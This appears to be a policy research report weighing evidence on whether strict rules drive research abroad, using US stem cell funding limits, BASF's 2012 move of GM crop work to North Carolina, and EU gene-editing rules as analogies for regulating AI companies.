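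The strongest objection is that research could leave slowly. Chips go out of date within a few years, so in the long run it matters more where a company installs its next chips than where it keeps its current ones. A developer could build its new data centres abroad, hire there, and let its American sites shrink. Its employees can also leave. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French AI company Mistral, and the American government did not stop them.

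Redwood Research answered that a gradual departure would also provoke a substantial backlash, and that a company would still find it very difficult to do without American banks and cloud providers. The government can also restrict gradual moves, as a Biden-era rule did before it was withdrawn, by requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. But Redwood's political forecast relies heavily on public shock, and a new data centre in the Gulf or a research office in London would cause little, because each would have an ordinary commercial explanation. Exit controls might even encourage such steps, since a company that feared being trapped later would have a reason to put its next site abroad while it still could. Legislators would therefore have more reason to believe a threat to invest abroad than a threat to leave.

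## How many stem cell scientists left the United States, and what happened to the work

No one has reliably counted the stem cell scientists who left the United States because of the 2001 funding limit, but the available evidence suggests that few did. American research on human embryonic stem cells fell well behind research elsewhere for about three years and then largely caught up. These findings come from a survey of scientists' plans, the addresses on their papers, and two studies of how much they published.

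### What scientists planned to do

In September and October 2005, Levine sent an online survey to 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit research institutes. He received 365 usable replies, a response rate of 35%. A little over half of the respondents ran their own laboratories, and most of the rest were postdoctoral researchers or advanced graduate students. Only about 35% had worked with human embryonic stem cells. Levine's group of 265 embryonic stem cell scientists also included respondents who thought they were likely to use the cells later.

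Biologists change jobs for many reasons, so Levine needed to know how many would consider moving anyway. In January 2006 he asked members of two American societies, one for biochemists and one for physiologists, similar questions and obtained 1,029 usable replies from people who did not study stem cells. Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought it likely (six or more on a ten-point scale) that they would leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% in the other fields.

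These figures do not show that a third of the field was about to emigrate, because Levine asked about leaving an institution. A scientist hoping to move between two Boston universities would count, and many people who expect to change jobs never do. The survey also took place almost a year after California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, so scientists who disliked the federal policy had good reason to look there before looking abroad.

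The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to policy. Only 48% of the stem cell laboratory heads had tenure, compared with 72% of the others, and only 19% were over 55, compared with 39%. Tenured and older scientists were less likely to expect a move, whatever they studied. Once Levine controlled for these differences, for where people had been born and educated, and for their state's policies, working on stem cells no longer made a statistically significant difference to how likely a laboratory head was to leave.

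The survey could also have missed some of the damage. Anyone who had already emigrated, as Pedersen had in 2001, was outside it.

Junior scientists move often in every field, because their posts are temporary. About 73% of those in stem cell research expected to leave their institution, slightly fewer than the 79% in other fields. But when Levine asked where they would most like to go, 21% of the junior stem cell scientists named another country, compared with 7% of the others. That comparison rests on 148 replies. Many of the people who chose another country had been born and trained outside the United States, so Levine thought the difference probably reflected the larger number of foreigners in stem cell research, who would have been going home.

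He still saw a risk that the United States could run short of trained scientists, even if no established American researchers left. This could happen if uncertainty about policy kept young Americans out of the field and foreign students who planned to return home took their places.

### The effect of restrictive state laws

Levine's best evidence that rules push scientists out concerns state laws, which were often stricter than the federal policy. Restrictions on embryo research in Louisiana and South Dakota prevented scientists from making new cell lines. Arkansas, Indiana and Iowa banned the cloning technique that scientists hoped would produce cells matched to a patient. A broadly worded 1989 Pennsylvania law made some experiments on an "unborn child" a felony, and it may have covered extracting stem cells from embryos.

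Levine measured how much more likely stem cell scientists were to expect to leave than other biologists in the same kind of state. A simple comparison between states would be misleading, because restrictive states might also have lower salaries or fewer biotechnology companies, and biologists of all kinds were more likely to expect to leave them. By Levine's measure, working in a restrictive state raised a stem cell laboratory head's score by 1.1 points on the ten-point scale. The increase was 1.2 points for those who used or expected to use human embryonic cells, but that result was significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence.

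About a fifth of the stem cell laboratory heads, only some 40 people, worked in restrictive states. Everything Levine measured, including age and tenure, explained about 15% of the variation in the answers. The finding is still useful for thinking about AI rules. Several of these laws banned work that federal policy had only declined to fund, so the finding suggests that a ban makes people more inclined to leave. However, a scientist in Pennsylvania could escape the state's law by moving to New Jersey, which is much easier than moving abroad.

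Supportive policies had a less certain effect. Stem cell scientists in states that encouraged the research gave slightly lower scores, as expected if they were content to stay, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What would make them move

Levine also asked stem cell scientists to rate eight factors that might influence a decision to move. They gave the highest average scores to the strength of the collaborator network and the quality of the facilities. When he asked for the most important factor, 37% of laboratory heads chose collaborators, and 35% of junior scientists chose the chance of a tenured post. Only 15% of laboratory heads and 11% of junior scientists chose state funding for stem cell research.

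These answers help explain why so many scientists stayed after 2001. The United States had become less attractive as a source of money, but leaving would also mean giving up colleagues and equipment, which mattered more to most of them. Levine warned smaller states that the importance of collaborators could also speed up departures, because a state with only a few leading stem cell scientists would find it harder to keep the rest or recruit others after losing one or two.

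Levine chose the eight factors because state governments might be able to influence them, so the ranking leaves out much that matters to people considering emigration, such as family, which some respondents wrote in. The ranking also doesn't show that money was unimportant, since money pays for facilities and helps attract collaborators.

Answers to another question suggest that enough money would attract scientists. New Jersey was debating whether to spend $150 million on new buildings and $230 million on research. Levine asked scientists outside New Jersey how interested they would be in working there if both proposals failed and if both passed. Their average interest rose from 3.0 to 6.9 on the ten-point scale. The increase is large, but expressing interest in a hypothetical job requires no commitment.

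### Where scientists moved

Scientists list their institution's address on their papers, so their publications show when they move. Researchers used these addresses to track biomedical scientists in the United States from 1998 to 2008 through MEDLINE, a database of more than 26 million publication records. For each year, they counted a move if a scientist published from a different city in the next two years than in the previous two.

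They then searched titles and abstracts to sort the scientists into four groups. The first had written about stem cells and human embryos, and was the most exposed to the funding limit. The second had written about embryonic stem cells but not human ones, and the third about other kinds of stem cells. The fourth had never mentioned stem cells in a paper or written one with somebody who had. Because research starts years before it is published, the researchers placed a scientist in a group from three years before the first relevant paper.

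From 1998 to 2002, human embryonic stem cell scientists who moved to another city were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists who moved. Their likelihood of going abroad rose suddenly in 2003 but soon fell back, and after 2005 it was below that of the other scientists.

The researchers found no conclusive evidence that Bush's decision had driven scientists abroad. The timing of the rise would fit, since finding a post abroad and moving a laboratory could easily take two years, but the margins of error for the two groups overlapped. The rise was clearer when the researchers compared the human embryonic group only with scientists who studied other stem cells. Still, they followed several groups over eleven years, so one unusual year could easily be chance.

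Scientists who worked on animal embryonic stem cells were more likely than other life scientists to go abroad for most of the period, including the years before Bush's decision, and neither that decision nor California's funding changed the pattern. Anyone who looked only at departures after 2001 might have wrongly blamed the funding limit for them.

### Proposition 71 and the move to California

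There is stronger evidence that scientists moved to California after Proposition 71, the November 2004 vote that created the state's stem cell programme. When a scientist working on human embryonic stem cells moved to another city, the probability that they chose California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006. Those already in California also became less likely to leave.

The state had spent little money when much of this happened. Lawsuits over the bonds kept its new stem cell institute from making its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006. A larger round of $151.5 million followed in August, after the state treasury had lent the institute money. Some scientists therefore seem to have moved because they expected the funding to come. The geneticists Copeland and Jenkins chose Singapore over Stanford rather than wait for it.

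The effect also wore off after 2006, when the probability of choosing California fell back to about 7%, the usual level for other life scientists. Perhaps most of the people who wanted to work there had already arrived.

Among scientists who moved, the share going to California rose and the share going abroad fell. The researchers behind the address data took this as a sign that California had attracted scientists who would otherwise have left the country. That is plausible, but part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a larger share going to California leaves a smaller share to go anywhere else.

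For the same reason, the figures cannot show how many scientists emigrated. The share going abroad in 2003 could have risen because more people left the country or because fewer changed jobs within it. The human embryonic group was also by far the smallest of the four, and most of its members did not move in any given year, so a few people's decisions could have changed the result.

The way the researchers formed the groups probably exaggerated emigration. Suppose two American biologists wanted to start working on human embryonic stem cells in 2002. One moved to Britain and published a paper on the cells in 2005. The other stayed, could not get funding and went back to studying mice. The first would count as a human embryonic stem cell scientist who went abroad, but the second would not be in that group at all. If the group contained too many people like the first, the true effect on emigration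 was even smaller than the uncertain rise in 2003 suggests.

Only 2.7% of the scientists in the human embryonic group worked for companies, so the address data provide almost no evidence about how businesses respond to rules.

### How far American research fell behind

Even if few scientists left, the work could have suffered. In the version of their study published in 2012, Furman and colleagues estimated that American research on human embryonic stem cells was 35 to 40% below the level expected without the policy change.

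To get this figure, they started with 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a scientific review the NIH published in June 2001. They counted the papers that cited each one, year by year up to 2007, and separated those whose main contact author was in the United States from the rest. Scientists usually cite the discoveries they build on, so these counts roughly measure how much follow-up research was done and where.

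America's share might have fallen without any change in policy, because other countries were investing more in science. Furman and colleagues therefore made the same counts for RNA interference, the gene-silencing method that FatStarfish also used for comparison. Stem cell research and RNA interference both grew out of American breakthroughs in cell biology in 1998, and both excited scientists. No special funding rule applied to RNA interference, and the two fields' methods differed too much for researchers to switch easily between them.

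To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that before 2001 American and foreign scientists each wrote 100 papers a year on stem cells and 100 on RNA interference. A few years later, each group writes 200 a year on RNA interference, but on stem cells foreign scientists write 200 and Americans only 120. Without the policy, Americans would have been expected to write 200 too, so the shortfall is 40%, although their stem cell papers increased by 20%. A shortfall in this kind of study means that Americans published less than the comparison predicts, even if they published more than before.

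The estimated shortfall averaged 35 to 40%, but it varied widely over time. In 2001, American output was about 51% below the level that the comparison implied. The shortfall peaked at about 59% in 2002 and 2003, then fell to 29% for 2004 to 2007. By 2007, output was no longer statistically distinguishable from the implied level.

### How much of the shortfall was due to the policy

The shortfall in 2001 came too early for Bush's August decision to have caused most of it. Furman and colleagues estimated that a project takes six months to a year to lead to a publication, so most papers published in 2001 came from work that began before the announcement. They attributed the shortfall that year to uncertainty after the November 2000 election, when scientists did not know whether the new administration would carry out the NIH's guidelines. This explanation is reasonable and fits Pedersen's account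 of why he left, but it leaves little time for research to slow down and for the effect to reach the journals. Some of the difference in 2001 may have had another cause, and Furman and colleagues acknowledged that unobserved factors could have played a part.

The comparison group also matters. Furman and colleagues tried two others. Papers that had appeared next to the 16 stem cell papers in the same journals gave similar results. Compared with research on adult and animal stem cells, however, American work on human embryonic cells fell significantly behind only in 2002 and 2003.

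They considered other stem cell research a poor comparison because scientists who could not get money for work on human embryonic cells might have switched to it. But switching should have made the gap look larger, since each switch would reduce output in one field and increase it in the other. The smaller gap could mean that the dispute held back American stem cell research in general, because many laboratories used several kinds of cell. It could also mean that the comparison with RNA interference overstates the policy's effect.

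Furman and colleagues' estimate is better understood as a measure of scientific activity around the discovery than as a count of lost experiments. A paper that cites an early discovery may be a study of mice or a review of the field rather than a new experiment on the same cells. The 16 papers they followed received an average of about 32 citations each per year, but Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers about human embryonic stem cells themselves in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so many of the citing papers must have been about something else.

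### The burden of separate laboratories

The requirement to keep federally funded work separate from work on newer cell lines helps explain both the shortfall and the recovery. Scientists could avoid having to separate their work by using only the approved lines, but researchers had grown all of those on mouse cells, a method that soon became outdated and made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments for people. The lines also deteriorated, and Levine cited a study of nine of them that found serious abnormalities as the cells aged.

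Scientists who wanted to study newer stem cell lines needed a second laboratory, and they could not use federally funded equipment there, so a scientist who already had the right microscope might have to buy another. The two laboratories had to be separate in organisation as well as location, and scientists had to keep private donations apart from federal money in each project. All this was legal, but a scientist first had to find a donor, space and somebody to run the accounts.

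Harvard set up its Stem Cell Institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Several Harvard professors kept separate laboratories for human embryonic stem cells. But grants to researchers came to only $1.8 million in 2005, compared with $15.6 million in 2009. According to Furman and colleagues, even leading universities took a few years to raise the money, build what they needed to comply with the rules and start producing important research.

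Less wealthy universities found this harder. On average, output fell about 33% short at the 25 leading American research universities and 46% short at other American institutions. The leading universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. The others fell behind earlier and had not fully recovered by 2007.

In this case the best-placed scientists also had the best chance of finding money at home, and their universities did better than the rest. This weakens the claim that the best researchers leave first because they have the most offers from abroad. The policy probably did more to concentrate research in rich institutions than to send their leading scientists abroad.

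### Working with foreign partners

American scientists could also stay in the United States and collaborate with scientists in countries that allowed and funded more research. The foreign partner could work with newer cell lines while the American laboratory did another part of the project. Furman and colleagues found that papers coauthored by American and foreign scientists fell behind in 2001 but not in later years. Papers with only American authors fell further behind.

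Vakili and colleagues also found signs that Americans chose partners partly because of other countries' rules. They classified 34 countries as flexible and 10 as constrained in their policies on human embryonic stem cells. From 2002 to 2010, American scientists in the field worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones. In other stem cell research and RNA interference, the ratio was only 1.5. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author.

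Some of this work could count as relocation, because part of a project moved to a place with a more favourable policy. But the American scientist kept a job, a laboratory and a share of the credit in the United States. Such an arrangement would not appear in emigration statistics and would look like a success in statistics on American publications.

### Whether the United States lost ground in the long run

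Vakili and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion than Furman and colleagues, mainly because they looked at a longer period. They examined 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and compared their authors' countries with those of authors in other stem cell research and in RNA interference.

| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
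|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was at least as large in human embryonic stem cell research as in the two comparison fields. Britain was second, with 8%. These totals for the whole period are consistent with the early shortfall, because so few papers appeared in the first years that even a large American deficit then would hardly affect them.

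The figures are more striking for the constrained countries, which included Germany, France, Japan and Italy. As a group, their share of human embryonic stem cell papers was less than half their share of papers in the other fields. Many of them restricted the research itself, not just government funding for it. The comparison does not prove that the laws caused the difference, because Vakili and colleagues also considered cultural attitudes when classifying countries, and those attitudes could have reduced interest in the work. But it is consistent with the idea that legal restrictions harm a field more than a partial loss of public money does. The figures do not show that German or Japanese scientists emigrated. The missing research may never have started, or scientists elsewhere may have done it.

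Vakili and colleagues attributed much of the American recovery to state funding. Until about 2007, publication trends were similar in states that funded the research and states that did not. Publications then rose sharply in the states that had begun funding in 2005 or 2006 and fell in those that never did. California eventually accounted for 30% of publications and Massachusetts for 12%.

But state money cannot explain how the recovery began, because New Jersey made the first state grants in December 2005, and Furman and colleagues found that American output was already recovering in 2004. Private money and foreign partners are more likely explanations for its start, and state programmes may have helped sustain it. The states that provided money already had strong universities and biotechnology industries, so some of their later growth might have happened anyway.

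### The work that did shift abroad

The United States lost more ground in the production of new stem cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), cited by Vakili and colleagues, found that the American share of papers on deriving new lines fell by about 6% relative to American performance in the field overall. Countries with flexible policies did more of this work, especially between 2002 and 2005. Papers on deriving lines made up less than a tenth of all papers on human embryonic stem cells, so the loss had little effect on total output. The loss may have mattered more than its size suggests, because other scientists depended on the lines.

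The federal government had never paid for deriving new stem cell lines, but the 2001 limit gave private American laboratories less reason to make them, because federally funded colleagues could not use them. Laboratories abroad could still supply researchers in their own countries.

Some foreign scientists saw the American policy as an opportunity. In interviews from Dominique McMahon's thesis, quoted by Vakili and colleagues, researchers in China, India and Brazil said the wider field of regenerative medicine was strategically important because the United States and some other countries were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cell research. They thought this gave them a real chance to make a difference.

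Furman and colleagues were more impressed by the scientists' willingness to find other ways of continuing their work than by the damage. They said that perhaps their biggest surprise was how well American research held up in the long term, and they suggested that the policy mattered less than total funding. This applies most clearly to a small field. The NIH spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, and private donors and companies seem to have provided a similar amount in the years after the 2001 decision. Donors and companies could not as easily have replaced the $5.5 billion that the NIH spent on cancer research in 2008.

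### American policy since 2009

The NIH approved the first newer stem cell lines in December 2009, nine months after Obama's order ended the 2001 limit on federal funding. Federally funded scientists no longer needed a second laboratory to work on the newly approved lines. But Furman and colleagues noted that the political and legal challenges that followed the order made the future of federal funding uncertain again.

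The dispute returned in January 2026 with the NIH's pause on new lines. The NIH was considering alternatives to embryonic cells, including induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed to behave much like embryonic ones. Scientists did not have this method in 2001. It gives them another way to stay in the country if the government restricts embryonic cells, though they disagree about how often the reprogrammed cells are an adequate substitute.

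The agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the pause temporary, according to the Progress Educational Trust. The pause resembled the 2001 limit in form but was much milder in practice, because scientists could choose from 503 approved lines instead of 21.

Scientific organisations objected anyway. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology asked the NIH on 14 April to start approving embryonic stem cell lines again, according to Randolph (2026) in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*. Opponents of the research wanted the government to go further, and 23 people signed a letter asking the NIH to permanently end applications for new lines and stop funding the research altogether, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research*.

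When members of Congress sent a similar letter to President Trump, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) responded by pointing out that federal funding for this work had begun under Bush and continued under Obama, Trump and Biden. Scientists who had once criticised Bush's decision as a restriction could now cite it as a precedent for funding the research.

Ending all federal funding would be harder on laboratories than the 2001 limit, which let them keep using federal money for work on approved lines while they looked for other funds to study new ones. California might help again, but *NIH fetal tissue research ban unfolding; hESC work next?* (2025), a post on the stem cell blog The Niche, argued that the state's agency could not make up for the loss of all NIH support.

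## What BASF moved in 2012, and why

Few stem cell scientists seem to have left the United States after 2001, but BASF closed research sites in Germany and Sweden and moved jobs to North Carolina. Its figures suggest that about 60 of the roughly 840 jobs in its plant biotechnology business moved from Europe to the United States. BASF planned to eliminate more jobs than it moved, and it kept two of its main research laboratories in Europe.

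### How many jobs left Europe

GM Watch, a website critical of GM crops, reproduced the full text of BASF's announcement of 16 January 2012 in *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012). BASF's subsidiary BASF Plant Science then employed 157 people at its headquarters in Limburgerhof, 57 in Gatersleben in eastern Germany and six in Svalöv, Sweden. BASF planned to close the Gatersleben and Svalöv sites and keep 11 posts in Limburgerhof, some of them to deal with European regulation. Over two years it would transfer 123 posts from the two German sites to its other plant biotechnology sites, "mainly Raleigh", and cut another 78. Overall, Europe would have 140 fewer posts.

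BASF did not say how many posts were going to America, but its other figures allow an estimate. Europe lost a post whenever BASF cut one there or moved one to Raleigh, but not when it moved one from Limburgerhof to Berlin. If all 78 cuts were in Europe, the other 62 of the 140 lost posts must have gone overseas, and the remaining 61 of the 123 transferred posts must have gone to other European sites.

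An even split does not fit well with "mainly Raleigh". Perhaps BASF moved more than 62 posts to America and created some new ones in Europe, which would have lowered the net loss. If all 123 transferred posts had gone to America, Europe would have lost 201 posts, unless BASF also created 61 in Europe. Reducing Limburgerhof to 11 posts and closing the other two sites would affect 209 posts, eight more than the total of transfers and cuts.

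These were also plans for jobs, and what happened to the employees may have been different. Some may have refused to move to Raleigh with their jobs, and BASF hoped to find other work within the company for those affected.

Several accounts made the move sound much larger. Chemistry World reported that BASF would move its biotechnology research and development to the United States, and the head of the German farming cooperatives described it the same way. *BASF Plant Biotechnology, Offshoring/Delocalisation in Germany* (2012), an entry in the EU agency Eurofound's database of large job cuts, classed the decision as offshoring to the United States, with up to 200 jobs lost in Germany. That total included jobs BASF was eliminating and jobs it was moving elsewhere in Europe, so it is about three times the likely number of research jobs lost to the United States.

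BASF said it would concentrate its research in Raleigh, Berlin and Ghent, and strengthen the two European laboratories. Peter Eckes, the president of BASF Plant Science, said that conditions for growing GM crops in Europe were unfavourable, but that Berlin and Ghent had world-class universities and research institutes. Levine's stem cell scientists had valued much the same things. *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012), an item in ISAAA's crop biotechnology newsletter, quoted Eckes as saying that the decision "does not mean we are pulling out of Europe completely".

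### BASF's existing base in North Carolina

BASF already had a site in Research Triangle Park, near Raleigh, North Carolina. It had opened the site in 1986, and BASF Plant Science had worked there since 1998. The EU's halt on new GM crops began that year, so the company had started plant biotechnology research there before it could know how long the halt would last. By early 2012 the site had about 780 employees, including many who worked on pesticides.

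Even the division's president, Eckes, may already have been in Research Triangle Park before the 2012 announcement. BASF's *Curriculum Vitae* (2014) for Eckes lists him as president of BASF Plant Science LP there from 2009. Before that, he ran crop protection research from Limburgerhof. If he did move in 2009, the 2012 announcement partly made official a shift that had already happened.

A month after the announcement, BASF (2012) said it would spend $33 million on nearly 80,000 square feet of laboratories, greenhouses and offices at the North Carolina site. This investment is not included in a count of transferred jobs, but BASF might have made it in Germany if it had expected to sell GM crops there. However, some of the new space was for insecticide research, which was unrelated to European objections to GM crops.

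When the buildings opened in September 2013, BASF had about 950 people at the site, 170 more than at the start of 2012. Even if 62 of the additional people filled posts moved from Germany, most of the growth came from something else. BASF still reported that its plant biotechnology business employed about 840 people worldwide, the same as before the move, although it may have repeated an old figure.

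### The crops BASF stopped developing

BASF ended several projects instead of moving them to Raleigh, which would have made little sense for crops designed only for European farmers. It stopped work on all such crops: Amflora, two similar starch potatoes called Amadea and Modena, two potatoes resistant to the disease late blight, and a wheat resistant to fungal disease.

The research that BASF continued was mostly for farmers outside Europe. It was working with Monsanto on higher-yielding and more drought-resistant crops, and the United States had approved their drought-tolerant maize at the end of 2011. BASF had also developed a soybean with Embrapa, a Brazilian agricultural research organisation, and Brazil had approved it in 2009. Moving more of this work to North Carolina brought it closer to BASF's main customers, which might have appealed to the company even if the EU had approved crops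 quickly.

The Amflora potato shows that a long approval process can damage a product, and that approval may not be enough to save it. Ordinary potato starch is a mixture of amylose and amylopectin. For some industrial uses, such as treating textiles, nearly pure amylopectin works better because it forms a clearer and stickier paste. Scientists at the Swedish plant breeder Svalöf Weibull altered a potato so that it produced only amylopectin. The application for approval dates from August 1996.

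The starch potato was an unusual GM crop. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) looks at the applications to market GM plants that were before the EU in September 2003. Only the starch potato had been modified to change the quality of the harvested crop. The others had traits that mainly help the grower, such as resistance to weedkillers or insects.

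The European Commission approved BASF's Amflora potato in March 2010. Nature Biotechnology's *BASF moves GM crop research to US* put the wait for approval at 13 years, during which BASF dealt with protesters and with sabotage at its German test sites. BASF gave up on the potato less than two years after the approval.

By then Amflora had a competitor, a conventionally bred potato with the same kind of starch, which the Dutch starch company AVEBE had been marketing since 2005. It needed no GM approval, and its growers had no reason to fear that protesters would dig up their fields. If the EU had approved Amflora within a few years, BASF could have reached customers first.

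Still, BASF had permission to grow Amflora when it stopped, so it did not abandon its one approved crop because of a refusal or a pending decision. Its other potatoes were still awaiting approval, and BASF at first continued their applications "to maintain all options". It withdrew them a year later, saying that it could not justify further investment in Fortuna, Amadea and Modena because of regulatory uncertainty and threats to destroy the fields (BASF, 2013).

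### Why BASF gave up on European fields

BASF's executives gave slightly different explanations. Stefan Marcinowski, the board member responsible for plant biotechnology, blamed a lack of acceptance among "the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians" and said it therefore made no business sense to keep investing in crops solely for Europe. He did not mention the approval system, but Eckes said that the "socio-political climate and the regulatory conditions" gave no sign that companies could sell GM plants successfully in Europe in the coming years.

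Others in the field stressed whichever obstacle concerned them most. Carel du Marchie Sarvaas of EuropaBio, the industry's lobby group in Brussels, told Nature Biotechnology that the episode was "a political failure". Alan Dewar, an independent entomologist, complained to Chemistry World that judges had been too lenient with protesters caught destroying field trials.

These causes are hard to separate because each made the others worse. Governments that deadlocked over GM crops had voters who disliked the crops, and the resulting delays gave protesters more seasons to attack trials.

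BASF also had reasons to blame the political climate for its decision. Companies that close research sites usually find that easier than blaming their own products or costs, and BASF had been warning European politicians since 2004 that it might leave. Its actions are therefore better evidence of its motives than its statements. It stopped developing crops for EU fields but expanded two laboratories inside the EU, in Berlin and Ghent, which a company trying to escape rules on laboratory research is unlikely to have done. This pattern fits a company that had given up on the EU market and was moving its headquarters closer to a better one.

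This is still evidence that strict product rules can affect where research happens. The approval system was one reason BASF saw no European market, and at least some German research jobs moved as a result. But the rules worked indirectly, by reducing what BASF could expect to earn from selling crops in Europe.

### Later cuts on both sides of the Atlantic

BASF soon made cuts in the United States too. In January 2013 it announced that it was ending both the potato applications and its American work on a more nutritious maize. It closed six field sites in Minnesota, Nebraska, Illinois and Iowa and cut about 40 jobs. American regulators had not blocked the crop. BASF said only that it continually reviewed whether its projects fitted its strategy and met their targets.

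BASF also began a project at the headquarters in North Carolina on maize that could resist fungal disease. The project built on similar research into soybeans, which BASF was still doing in Limburgerhof a year after announcing that it would keep only 11 posts there.

In February 2016, BASF (2016) announced a much larger cut, which would eliminate about 350 of its 700 posts in plant biotechnology research and development. Europe would lose 180 posts and North America 140. Harald Schwager, a board member, said that BASF was dropping projects with "extremely high technical challenges" that would need a lot of time and money. One was a fungus-resistant maize project begun in North Carolina three years earlier. BASF also closed its sites in India and Puerto Rico and a field station in Hawaii.

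BASF planned to cut more posts in Europe in 2016 than in 2012, and this time it did not blame European rules or opinion. Since it planned to cut 180 of these research posts in Europe, it must still have had at least that many there four years after its supposed departure. It listed Limburgerhof among the research and field sites it would shrink but keep.

BASF was still confident about this research in 2012, so the technical problems of 2016 do not explain its decision that year. But they do make it risky to blame the EU for the entire drop in European jobs between the period before 2012 and a few years later. Some of those jobs depended on projects that failed or became too expensive, and BASF would probably have cut them under any approval system.

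### Cancelled projects across the industry

BASF was not the first company to give up on GM crops for Europe. The best evidence on other developers comes from a study for the European Commission, published in 2003, during the halt in approvals. The researchers counted field trials and surveyed companies and research institutes about their cancelled projects.

A field trial is a small outdoor test of a crop, and developers need the results to apply for approval. They had to notify the national authority before starting one in the EU. Lheureux and Menrad counted 1,687 notifications from 1991 to 2001. According to GM Watch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, which reproduced a Nature Biotechnology report, the yearly number peaked at 254 in 1998, fell to 61 in 2001 and was heading for about 33 in 2002. American developers were notifying their government of 900 to 1,100 trials a year.

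Lheureux and Menrad warned against comparing the American and European totals directly, because American developers had to submit a notification every year, whereas a European one covered 2.6 years on average. The trends are easier to compare, and the United States had no similar fall. Lheureux and Menrad attributed the European decline mainly to the halt in approvals, but they also pointed to public opposition. The halt is a plausible cause, since a developer has little reason to pay for an outdoor test if nobody is approving crops.

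The survey suggests that much research stopped. About 39% of all respondents, and 61% of private companies, had cancelled a GM research project in the previous four years, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported in *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* that about 22% of respondents named legal uncertainty as their main reason. Others named low public acceptance and an uncertain market. BASF's executives gave much the same explanations nine years later.

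People soon described these cancellations as departures. CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU* reported a Commission warning that public fears were causing companies to leave, but supported it with the figures on field trials and cancelled projects. An industry response in Bionity's *Dramatic fall in EU genetically modified organism research, says report* went further, describing the development of new products as "being displaced to other countries". Some companies may well have cancelled a project in France and started a similar one in Iowa. The percentages do not show how many did, and a company that cancelled one project out of twenty would count the same as one that closed its whole programme.

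European scientists did early research on plants that produce medicines, often using tobacco, but very little of it reached field trials. Such plants accounted for 11% of the GM projects in European laboratories, and the EU had only 16 field trials of them from 1991 to 2001. Over roughly the same period, American authorities issued 198 permits or acknowledgements, covering 315 trials. The American government was also writing guidance to help companies develop these crops, so the difference may reflect encouragement there as well as discouragement in Europe.

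The halt in approvals is only part of the explanation. Trials of crops with altered starches, oils and other qualities fell as a share of all trials in the United States as well as in Europe. Lheureux and Menrad took this as a sign that such crops were hard to develop and sell anywhere. Amflora was one of these crops, so it might have struggled even if it had been approved sooner.

Not every large developer planned to follow BASF. Bayer CropScience, another German company, told Nature Biotechnology in 2012 that it had no plans to leave Europe and would keep an active research programme in Ghent. Its spokesman, Julian Little, called Europe "an excellent place to do research" but said that selling GM crops there was still difficult. Bayer and BASF therefore had similar views of Europe and faced the same rules, but only BASF was moving its plant biotechnology headquarters.

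### How breeders responded to the 2018 gene-editing ruling

A 2018 court decision provides a more recent test with a clear date. Gene editing lets scientists change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. The best-known method, CRISPR, became available in 2012 and was faster and more precise than older techniques. Many breeders hoped that the EU would treat edited plants like conventionally bred ones, but on 25 July 2018 its Court of Justice ruled that the GM crop laws applied to edited plants.

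Breeders who were already using the technique suddenly faced the same approval process that Amflora had. Their situation resembles that of an AI company under a new affirmative safety rule more closely than the slow development of European GM policy does, because they had active projects and had to decide what to do with them.

Wesseler, Politiek and Zilberman (2019), in *The Economics of Regulating New Plant Breeding Technologies*, surveyed Dutch plant breeders seven months after the ruling. They contacted 72 companies, and 33 replied. Dutch companies supply about 40% of the vegetable seeds traded worldwide. About 70% of respondents agreed that the ruling had reduced their company's investment in CRISPR, and 61% agreed that it had made the company less competitive. Vegetable breeders reported the greatest harm to investment. Companies with fewer than ten employees reported the least, perhaps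 because they could not have afforded much gene editing.

The breeders were nevertheless fairly optimistic that the EU would relax the law within five years. A company that expects this has a good reason to wait, since moving a research programme abroad costs money and the rule it wants to avoid may soon disappear.

Between January and May 2020, Jorasch (2020), in *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques*, asked 62 breeders more directly what they had done. About 40% of the small and medium-sized companies and a third of the large ones had stopped or reduced their gene-editing research after the ruling. About half of the small and medium-sized companies had kept at least some projects at the same level. Respondents could give several answers, because a company might drop one crop and continue with another.

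All of the large companies, and about 20% of the others, had shifted their product development focus to markets outside the EU. This is the best support in the survey for the view that strict rules drive research away, but only about six of the 62 companies were large. A company can also change its target market without moving its research, since a breeder can develop a crop for Brazilian farmers in a Dutch laboratory. Jorasch did write that bigger companies had moved activities out of the EU, and that these companies had large research budgets, so a simple count of companies would understate the loss. She did not say how many jobs or projects they had moved.

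Company size made a great difference. Large breeders already had research sites abroad and could move a project or field trial to one of them, much as BASF had done in 2012. Most small and medium-sized breeders sold mainly within the EU and had nowhere to move the work, so they were more likely to delay, narrow or drop it, and some projects never started.

Research that did not lead directly to a product was less affected. Many companies used gene editing to find out what a plant's genes do and then bred the useful traits into crops by conventional methods. They could continue this work in European laboratories without applying to sell a GM crop. Jorasch warned that a lack of field trial sites also held back this research, because scientists often need to see how an altered gene affects a plant outdoors.

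Jorasch managed advocacy on plant breeding for Euroseeds, the industry association whose members supplied most of the survey replies. Euroseeds ran the survey to provide evidence for a Commission study of the law, so the companies had an interest in reporting serious harm. Even so, only a minority said they had stopped or reduced their research.

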